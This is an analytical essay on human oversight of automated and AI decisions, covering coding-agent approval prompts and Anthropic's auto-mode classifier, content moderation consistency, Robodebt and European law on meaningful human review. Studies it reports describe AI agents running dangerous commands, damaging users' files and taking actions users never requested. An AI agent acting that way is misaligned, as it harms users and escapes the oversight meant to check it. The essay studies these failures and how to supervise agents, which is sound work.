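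It also matters who makes the final decision. If the classifier passed its 937 blocked commands to a person who could release them, and that person judged them as these testers did, only 137 would stay blocked, or 13 percent of all the dangerous commands. A person who knew that the classifier had objected would surely do better, but the study doesn't measure by how much.

Testers did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the decline that Mackworth found, but that decline explains only a small part of the testers' failure, because they approved about 83 percent of dangerous commands even early on. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, and the agent's other requests were presumably routine. The rarity of dangerous commands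 and deference to the agent may both have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

These figures call for some caution because Anthropic sells the product and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose database is at risk. Knowing that somebody was evaluating them could also have made them more careful. The commands were "clearly dangerous", which suits a classifier designed to block destructive actions. The results might be different for a command that is harmful only because of something the user knows.

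The most important omission is the false positive rate, meaning how often the testers rejected safe commands and how often the classifier did so in the same sessions. A tester who rejected everything would have scored 100 percent. The testers clearly did not do that, and a gap of 75 points is too large for a modest difference in false alarms to explain. But without the false positive rates, readers cannot tell how much safe work the classifier blocked in making its extra catches.

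Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, the sample included only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

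Outside research suggests that the testers' behaviour was not unusual. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

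### Commands and plans

In Anthropic's records of ordinary use, users reject 3 percent of requests to take a single action, such as running a command, but 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

A 3 percent rejection rate does not by itself show carelessness, because a careful user will approve nearly all commands if nearly all are safe. Users may also reject a plan without spotting any danger, because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach. The contrast suggests that people engage more with plans, which they see less often and can compare with what they wanted, but it does not prove that they are better at catching harmful ones.

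A user can read a single command and still be unable to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a Python script called setup.py looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises everything in the script, which the prompt does not display. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that this is typical, since products mostly ask about single commands and these prompts give users the least information.

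A larger unit of review can also hide problems. An agent may depart from its plan, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. Approving a plan protects the user only if something prevents the agent from going beyond it.

The same choice arises outside software. A Cigna doctor who signed denials in batches could not have judged each one, but might have carefully considered whether the nerve test belonged on the company's list. That review could have stopped a bad rule, but it could not have identified a patient whose medical record justified the test, so someone would still have to read individual files where such exceptions are likely.

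### When a person and a machine do better together

Anthropic's study covers one task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

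| Performance of the combination | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Same comparison, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Same comparison, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Same comparison, for decisions | −0.27 |
| Same comparison, for creating content | +0.19 |

The result for creating content could be due to chance, but its difference from the result for decisions was statistically significant.

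AI usually helped people, but on average the better of the two working alone did better than both together. In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were right about 55 percent of the reviews, and with the AI they reached 69 percent. They were right about 81 percent of the birds, and with the AI they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine, while people who are worse than the machine tend to overrule it when it is right.

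This is a reason not to give a person the final say on every case simply because it seems safer. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as reviewers usually do. As AI systems improve, that arrangement will probably lose accuracy on more tasks. But the experiments varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular operation. Only three divided the work in advance so that the person and the AI each did what they were better at. Their results point to a gain, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

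The machine's explanations and confidence scores, which product designers often offer as a cure for automation bias, made no significant difference on average. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that may explain why: explanations can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation that points to the relevant clause in an insurance policy may help a reviewer, but a fluent paragraph that she has no time to verify may just make the answer more convincing.

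### Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments let agencies use algorithms on condition that an official oversees the decisions. Ben Green (2022) of the University of Michigan argues that these rules can do more harm than good. People generally cannot provide the oversight the rules require, so the rules do not prevent the harm that flawed algorithms cause, but they do make those algorithms look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who was supposed to catch it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*), because the official absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact.

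Green would instead put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. Its justification would then need democratic review and approval.

One reply to Green is that reviewers prevent some harm, and those in Michigan's unemployment system seem to have spared many people a false accusation. But the case also supports Green's argument, because 44 percent of the fraud findings were wrong even with a reviewer involved. A system with that error rate should not be running, and a rule that required a reviewer would have permitted it.

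Others agree that a reviewer's mere presence achieves little, but they blame working conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. Spatola wants agencies to test whether officials can still detect errors after long exposure to a system, and to monitor over-reliance once the system is in use. Green's position is similar in that he too would allow oversight supported by evidence. The disagreement is over whether an agency must wait for that evidence before it proceeds. Green thinks it must, whereas a requirement to provide training and better working conditions would let the agency proceed while it found out whether those measures worked.

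An attentive official can provide a hearing despite being poor at finding mistakes in a thousand files, so Green's evidence does not reduce the hearing's value. It does mean that the agency should not treat the hearing as proof that the algorithm is safe.

Green's alternative relies on public approval of a system, which does not correct a wrong decision about one person, so even a well-justified algorithm needs a way to reopen individual cases. But the experiments on attention mostly support his narrower claim that requiring a reviewer does not make an unproven system safe to adopt.

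### Which remedies work

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to help reviewers, including breaks, rotation and prompts to give reasons, but they don't test any of them. The evidence from elsewhere is uneven.

**Breaks and rotation.** Breaks have been studied the longest. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second break every 5 minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. A platform that copied this schedule would need roughly a tenth more reviewers. Rotation, which moves people between tasks or between versions of a task with and without AI help, should offer some of the same relief, and working without AI may preserve skill, but there is less direct evidence for it. Neither is likely to help much with errors that a fresh reviewer misses. Even if breaks had kept Anthropic's testers at their early level all session, the testers would have blocked only about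 17 percent of the dangerous commands.

Having reviewers judge each case before they see the machine's answer is the most direct remedy for automation bias, and *Trusting the Tool* cites experimental evidence that it reduces over-reliance. It also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before the machine could influence her. The drawback is that she has to do the whole task herself, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

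Hiding the detector's answer from reviewers is also difficult. If a queue contains only flagged posts, reviewers know that the detector flagged every post they see. To hide its answer, the platform in the running example would have to mix in unflagged posts. If it added one for every flagged post, it would need 324 reviewers a day instead of 162, and the harmful share of the queue would fall from 23 to about 12 percent. Reviewers would defer less to the detector, but they may miss more harmful posts because those posts would be rarer.

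**Requiring reasons.** Mitchell and colleagues propose requiring the reviewer, at important moments, to answer a question such as what assumption her approval depends on. She has to look at the evidence to answer well, and an empty answer is easy to spot later. But reviewers can paste in the same sentence every time, and a platform that requires reasons only for rejections makes approval the easier choice. Even 30 seconds of writing per case would add about 162 hours of work a day in the running example, or 27 more reviewers. Asking for reasons makes more sense where a mistake would be serious.

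Wolfe's laboratory tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Having two people search together did not help, and neither did forcing people to respond more slowly. These results give managers reason to doubt that adding a second reviewer or a minimum reading time would help. Only a burst of practice in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right worked, and it also produced more false alarms. Rewards may help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than its reward.

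Giving reviewers fewer prompts may reduce fatigue, but the simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) suggests that this helps only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter. That result is based on assumed rates of fatigue, not observations of people.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an AI agent, using 113 participants with no professional software background. The agent took 18 actions over a simulated day, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed each action themselves, and a model reviewed the actions for the second group. The third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule allowed the action, required the agent to ask first, or prohibited it.

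The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But the people who used them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when prompted. The rules also did not reliably reduce total time once Yan included the time needed to set them. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment does not show why people with fewer prompts approved more of the overreach.

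People who approved each action did far better here than Anthropic's testers. They blocked roughly 60 percent of the overreach, slightly more than the model did. Their session was short, the prompts described each action in plain language, and they might have wanted to stop more than a third of the actions. Their better performance is consistent with the research on rare targets, although declining an unwanted purchase is also easier than recognising a dangerous command.

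## Consistency: people and classifiers compared

Two rested and attentive reviewers can read the same post and reach different decisions. One would restore the post in which the woman quoted a stranger's insult, and the other would leave it down, so her result depends on who opens her case. A program can apply one rule to every post, and Meta gives better consistency as a reason for its move to AI enforcement. But a program can be consistently wrong, and it doesn't always give the same answer for the same post.

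### Agreement with others, with oneself and with the right answer

Researchers measure agreement between judges by giving the same cases to two people, two models, or a person and a model. They measure whether a judge agrees with herself by giving her an old case again without telling her. Agreement with the right answer is harder to measure because somebody has to supply that answer, and for a question such as whether a post is rude, it usually comes from other people.

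A person or classifier can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. A rule that removes every post containing a certain slur always gives the same result for the same post, but it wrongly removes posts that quote the slur to report abuse.

Disagreement between reviewers reveals more about their accuracy than agreement does. If a post either breaks the rules or doesn't, and two reviewers give different answers, one of them must be wrong. Two reviewers who differ on 20 percent of posts therefore have error rates that add up to at least 20 percent, an average of at least 10 percent each. A platform can work this out without knowing any of the right answers. But it can't conclude that reviewers who always agree are accurate, because they may make the same mistakes.

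### Allowing for chance

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 posts. Each flags 50, and they give the same answer on 950, or 95 percent.

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| First reviewer clears | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Most of this agreement comes from posts that both reviewers cleared. Of the 50 posts the first reviewer flagged, the second flagged only half. If each had flagged 5 percent of the posts at random, both would have flagged 0.25 percent and both would have cleared 90.25 percent, so they would have agreed on 90.5 percent.

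Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two judges, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for blind guessing. For these reviewers, it is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.47, so they achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

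Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently. For two possible answers, it sets pₑ at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of posts that the judges flag. In the example, pₑ is only 0.095 and AC1 is 0.94. When two people clear nearly everything, their agreement counts mostly as luck under kappa. AC1 is based on the assumption that most of those posts were easy and the reviewers judged them properly. The same 1,000 decisions therefore look mediocre by kappa and excellent by AC1, so readers need to know which measure was used and how rare the flags were to interpret a score.

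### How much people differ

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test at an insurance company. They asked underwriters, who price policies, to quote independently for the same invented customers. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent. The median difference was 55 percent of the average of the two quotes, as with quotes of $9,500 and $16,700. Claims adjusters at the company, who estimate the cost of claims, differed by 43 percent.

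People also give different answers to the same question at different times. The book cites an experiment in which software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, and their two estimates differed by 71 percent on average.

In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested its reviewers by sending 882 submitted papers to two committees that worked separately. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23 percent of the papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on about 35 percent, so kappa was roughly a third. If each paper had a right answer, the committees were wrong about at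 least 11.5 percent of them on average. The reviewers were experts with weeks to think, so lack of time cannot fully explain inconsistency in faster kinds of review.

A whole group of reviewers can also change how it labels content. Meta estimates how much harmful content people see by having reviewers label samples of what users viewed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram as 0.09 to 0.11 percent in late 2025, up from 0.06 to 0.07 percent. The company attributes the rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples, so users may have seen no more of this content than before.

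### How much models differ from people and from each other

Bluesky, a social network, publishes the labels that its moderation service attaches to posts, so outsiders can compare models' decisions with the service's. For *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 520 posts that Bluesky had labelled rude and 786 random posts without a label. Two of the researchers and seven language models judged each post against Bluesky's one-sentence definition of rudeness.

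The models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84 to 91 percent of the posts. The moderators and the two researchers agreed with one another on 83 to 92 percent, so replacing one of them with a model would have barely changed the level of agreement. The models disagreed with people mostly on posts where people also disagreed with one another. When all three human judgements matched, the models matched them in 91 to 98 percent of cases.

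About 40 percent of these posts were labeled rude, far more than in ordinary traffic, so judges who flagged at that rate would agree by chance only about 52 percent of the time. If the models flagged a similar share, their 84 to 91 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.67 to 0.81. That is much higher than the kappa for the two reviewers in the table, even though they agreed 95 percent of the time.

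The test was easy in some respects, because every post was in English and had no images, links or surrounding conversation. Some of the agreement also came from filters run by the companies that host the models. These filters block input that the companies consider harmful, and the researchers counted each blocked post as a flag. For OpenAI's GPT-5, this happened with 136 posts in the rudeness test.

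*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which process images as well as text, on 4,000 Bluesky posts. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, two of the models, gemma4 and qwen3.5, agreed with each other at an AC1 of 0.78. They agreed more on the other three groups of posts, which included 1,000 drawn at random, presumably because those groups contain more harmless posts, which are usually easy to clear.

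The random posts show that agreement is weak evidence of correctness. The researchers judged 58 percent of gemma4's flags and 56 percent of qwen3.5's to be wrong. Bluesky's labels are also a poor standard for judging correctness, since they covered only 12 percent of the harmful posts in this sample. These percentages are rough because only about 27 of the random posts were harmful, and no professional moderators helped decide which ones.

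Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models to quote the parts of the policy that supported their decisions. When the two models chose the same label, they mostly cited the same rules, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between how often each model cited each rule. The correlation fell to 0.58 when they chose different labels. When the models disagreed over whether a post was rude or acceptable, gemma4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, and qwen3.5 more often cited the exceptions to it.

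Two of the researchers then chose the better decision in each dispute. Their kappa was only 0.27, although the team had reached 0.81 when it first labelled the posts. The policy allowed more than one reading, and people who knew it well could not settle which was right, so the models' disagreements were not simply mistakes by one of them. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) also found that people and models both took longer to choose between pairs of offensive posts when the choice was harder.

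### What changes a model's answer

Unlike a fixed rule, a language model may give different answers to the same input. Both Bluesky studies set the models' temperature to zero where the provider allowed it. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of words, so the studies do not measure how much a model's answers would vary across ordinary repeated runs.

Even at zero temperature, a model's answers can vary. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked one model the same question 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The server processes requests in groups, and the size of a group slightly changes how the computer rounds its calculations. This can change one word, after which the rest of the text diverges. A yes or no answer should vary much less, because long texts like these have many more chances to diverge.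 Decisions are most likely to change on posts where the model is almost evenly divided, which are often the ones a user would dispute.

The way instructions are written also affects a model's consistency. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and separators, and one model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. That model dates from 2023, and newer ones appear steadier. When Majumdar and colleagues varied how much of Bluesky's policy they put in the prompt, 95 to 96 percent of the models' predictions stayed the same.

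However, adding the detailed rules also roughly halved the share of random posts that the models flagged. Both results can be true because a model that flags 8 percent of posts under one prompt and 4 percent under another may have changed its answer on only 4 percent of them. An engineer who checks overall stability would see the two prompts as nearly equivalent, but half of the people whose posts the model flagged under the first prompt would have kept them under the second.

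A new version of a model can have the same effect without any change to the policy. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4 answered 21 percent of a set of sensitive questions in March 2023 and 5 percent in June. Switching to another company's model can matter just as much. With the same full policy and the same random posts, the precision and recall that Majumdar and colleagues report imply about 33 flags per 1,000 posts for gemini3.5 and about 50 for gpt5.6. A platform that switched from gemini3.5 to gpt5.6 would in effect tighten its rules, even though the written policy stayed the same.

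Consistency across languages is a separate problem, and it affects people as well as software. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to examine how it had moderated posts during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (2022) found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. At the time, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. It may also have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. Meta says its newer systems cover the languages of 98 percent of people online, whereas its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. A system can process a language without judging it well, and the rudeness test on Bluesky used English posts, so it cannot show how well classifiers judge other languages.

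### When every similar case gets the same error

Suppose a platform judges 20,000 harmless posts, of which 1,000 quote a slur to report abuse. Its reviewers wrongly remove 10 percent of all the posts, more or less at random. A classifier wrongly removes all 1,000 quotations and keeps every other post.

| | Reviewers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All posts wrongly removed | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Quotations wrongly removed | 100 | 1,000 |
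| Quotations still removed after a second judgement | 10 | 1,000 |

The classifier looks better on error rate alone, because it makes half as many mistakes as human reviewers. But it removes every post that quotes abuse, so nobody on this platform can report abuse by quoting it. A woman who posts ten such quotations will probably lose one to human reviewers, but she loses all ten to the classifier. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently, the second restores 90 of the 100 quotations that the first removed, while running the classifier again restores none.

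Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein reject the idea that scattered errors cancel out. An insurer that overcharges one customer and undercharges another has made two mistakes. They express the total error of a set of numerical judgements as follows:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is how widely the errors scatter around that average. Suppose underwriters are right on average but typically miss by $30, while a model always charges $20 too much. The underwriters' mean squared error is 900 and the model's is 400, so the model is more accurate by this measure. Yet over 10,000 customers, the model overcharges by $200,000 in total, while the underwriters' errors will usually add up to a few thousand dollars in either direction.

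So the book is right about each customer, but errors can still cancel across a group. Whether a group suffers depends mainly on bias. A company that replaces its reviewers with a single model removes most of the noise but takes on whatever bias the model has. How much it loses depends on how independent its reviewers' errors were. Those errors are never fully independent, because reviewers attend the same training, read the same guidance and may share the same prejudices.

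Software can also spread a person's error by repeating it. BSR reports that in May 2021 a worker at one of Meta's contractors copied terms from a US government list of sanctioned groups and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Al-Aqsa is part of an armed group's name, but it is also the name of a mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Instagram then hid the hashtag from search results for everyone. A reviewer who made the same mistake while judging posts one at a time would have affected only the posts in her queue. More recently, Meta reported that a bug had more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025, without saying which system had failed.

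Uniform errors are easier to repair once somebody finds them. Meta could restore the hashtag for every user by deleting one line, but if reviewers had made the errors, it would have to retrain or correct hundreds of them separately. Uniform errors should also be easier to find, because a hundred wrong decisions with the same cause form a pattern. The harm depends on how long somebody takes to look for the pattern and act on it.

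### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 as a way to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The government already compared the earnings recipients reported to the welfare agency with those employers reported to the tax office. The comparison was difficult because the agency calculated benefits by the fortnight, while the tax office's figures often covered a whole year.

Robodebt spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the result as what she had earned in each of them. If she had reported earning less in a fortnight, it treated the difference as evidence of a debt.

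For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 between July and December, lose her job, and then receive benefits for the 13 fortnights until the end of June, truthfully reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads her income over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the system calculates that the agency overpaid her by A$400 each fortnight, or A$5,200 in all, even though she owes nothing.

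The rule works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people receive benefits because their work is irregular or has stopped. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment, but those errors did not produce debt notices, so they did not help people wrongly accused of owing money.

Staff sometimes used averages before Robodebt. They could also investigate a discrepancy by asking employers for pay records, according to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. The new system largely dropped that step. Instead, recipients were asked to explain the discrepancy themselves, often for jobs they had left years earlier. If they did not answer or could not find their payslips, the system used the average.

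Removing the check made the scheme fast. The agency went from handling about 20,000 discrepancies a year to sending about 20,000 letters a week by late 2016. Checking a week's letters would have taken 10,000 hours, even at half an hour each, which is little time to obtain and read an employer's records.

In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it could not lawfully establish a debt from averaged income alone. In May 2020, it promised to refund about 470,000 debts. In 2021, the court approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them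 for debts. In 2025, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

Robodebt used no machine learning, and it was perfectly consistent, in that two people with the same records always received the same answer. Its arithmetic was correct, but it wrongly assumed that people earn evenly over time. The staff whom the scheme bypassed could have seen from a payslip that this was false. The scheme's consistency later made mass refunds possible, because the government could identify the affected debts by the method used to calculate them. Officials had received legal warnings about averaging income before the scheme began, so difficulty in finding the error does not explain the delay in correcting it.

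### Meta's change from reviewers to language models

Meta is similarly replacing people with software on a much larger scale, though with systems far more capable than Robodebt's averaging. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays a Financial Times report, says the company has moved roughly half of its human review requests to large language models and plans to exceed 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026. Outside contractors employ many of the reviewers who lose work. The newspaper expects the change to save billions of dollars a year, but Meta says its aim is better enforcement.

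The company says that in its tests since March, the models have made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more actual violations. If so, that would be a real improvement, because changing a threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error at once.

The size of the improvement is hard to judge because both figures are relative to human performance, which Meta has not described. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that about one in ten removals was wrong, but that figure covers decisions by people and software together. Suppose reviewers alone make 100 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. The models would then make 87. If the models' speed led Meta to judge 15 percent more cases, it would make about as many mistakes as before.

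An average can also improve while one group's results get worse. Suppose 80 percent of the decisions concern posts in English, where mistakes fall from 100 to 75 per 1,000, and the rest concern posts in other languages, where they rise from 100 to 135. The overall rate falls from 100 to 87 per 1,000, a 13 percent improvement. Meta reports very uneven results. In early tests on sexual solicitation, its AI systems made over 60 percent fewer mistakes than people, so if the later tests are comparable, the gain in some other areas must be below 13 percent.

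Several employees gave a different account to the Guardian, which published it on 25 November 2026. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the article as quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). The employees said that the AI systems often misread context, especially outside English, and remove posts that should stay. They also said that each failure reaches more users because the software works much faster than people, and that users who lose a post or an account now find it harder to reach someone who can reverse the decision.

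The employees could be right about this even if Meta's figures are accurate. A company can reduce its average error while making more mistakes in Arabic or Portuguese, and it can improve the initial decision while cutting the staff who correct the remaining errors. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the available accounts of Meta's tests do not explain how the company ran them, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. Nobody outside the company has verified the results.

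The employees' evidence has gaps too. They spoke anonymously, and the published accounts include no error rate or sample of wrongly removed posts. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026. Infobae says 514 of these were on Meta's platforms, while other outlets attribute all 657 to Meta. Either number is well above the 210 it recorded on Meta in all of 2025, but people may also have become more likely to report incidents. A recorded incident does not show that the decision was wrong or that AI made it.

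The four co-chairs of the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, take a position between the two. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), they see potential in Meta's plan for fewer wrongful removals and better explanations, but warn that it is "not without risk". In June 2026, the Board recommended human review of difficult appeals over disabled accounts, Infobae reports.

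A more basic uncertainty is whether the human decisions used to test the systems are correct. Meta compares each system's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers, and The Decoder reports that the models learned from past human decisions. If those reviewers misunderstood a dialect, the models may have learned the same misunderstanding, and a test against similar reviewers would count it as correct. The models would then apply it to every post in that dialect, including posts that some less experienced reviewers used to judge correctly. Meta says it will strengthen its specialised teams. It will need them because language and slang will keep changing, and someone has to decide which answers are right before anyone can count mistakes.

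## What the law counts as human review

Some laws give people extra rights when software alone decides their case, and others forbid such decisions. Under both, it matters whether an employee who clicked "approve" counts as having taken part in the decision. The legal tests differ in wording, but most depend on whether the reviewer could see the evidence, understand the software's output, spend enough time on the case, and change the result. Lawmakers, courts and regulators have written very little about time, but a good deal about the other three.

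### A score that counted as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, the company must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

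A company could try to stay outside Article 22 by having an employee sign every decision. Regulators have long warned against this. According to Data Protection Report's summary of their advice, reviewers must check the system's recommendation and must not "routinely" apply it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether reviewers are doing this, because a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness.

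The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide how the law applies when one company runs the software and another employs the person who uses its output. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The agency told OQ the score and, in broad terms, how it calculates scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that its clients made the lending decisions.

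In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The CJEU reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in OQ's protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the credit agency would not have to. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person objects.

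So the owner of a detector cannot avoid Article 22 by passing the score to someone else to act on. The court gave no figure for "strongly", so it is less clear how much independence the lender must show. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a bank's threshold. If staff refuse 990 of them, the score plainly dominates the decisions. If they refuse 700, a court would probably want to know how they chose the other 300. The test concerns the score's influence rather than its accuracy, so even a very accurate score counts as the decision if lenders nearly always follow it.

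### Uber's symbolic reviews

In April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether people at Uber had really reviewed the cases of several drivers. Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and they lost significant income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023). BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber told each driver the decision was final and the account could not be reactivated.

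Uber argued that its specialist staff had examined the signs of fraud. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, and the court found that their reviews were "only a symbolic act", in the words of Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The court also refused to let Uber rely on trade secrets to withhold information the drivers needed to understand the decisions.

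The case depended more on proof than on any fixed standard of review. Uber, unlike the drivers, could find out what its staff had looked at and for how long. The court expected Uber to demonstrate real human involvement, so gaps in its evidence counted against it. A company that wants a court to recognize its human review would therefore benefit from recording what reviewers opened, what training they had and whether they heard from the person affected.

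### Britain's test for every decision

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four articles, 22A to 22D. According to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026), they took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act 2018, applies the same definition to law enforcement.

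The Act also changed what happens when a decision fails the test. In the EU, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, but in the UK it is now usually lawful if the company tells the person about it and lets her respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, calls this a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026).

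The most detailed list of what a reviewer should be able to do is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where she can still affect it;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
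- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The reviewer has to apply these criteria to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have had no human involvement. Designing the system does not count either, and the review must happen before the company applies the decision to the person. The ICO gives the example of a manager who reviews data from an automated clocking-in system and then decides to warn an employee about lateness, which it counts as meaningful involvement. It does not count a case where a bank's software sets a customer's credit limit and a person looks at it only if the customer objects.

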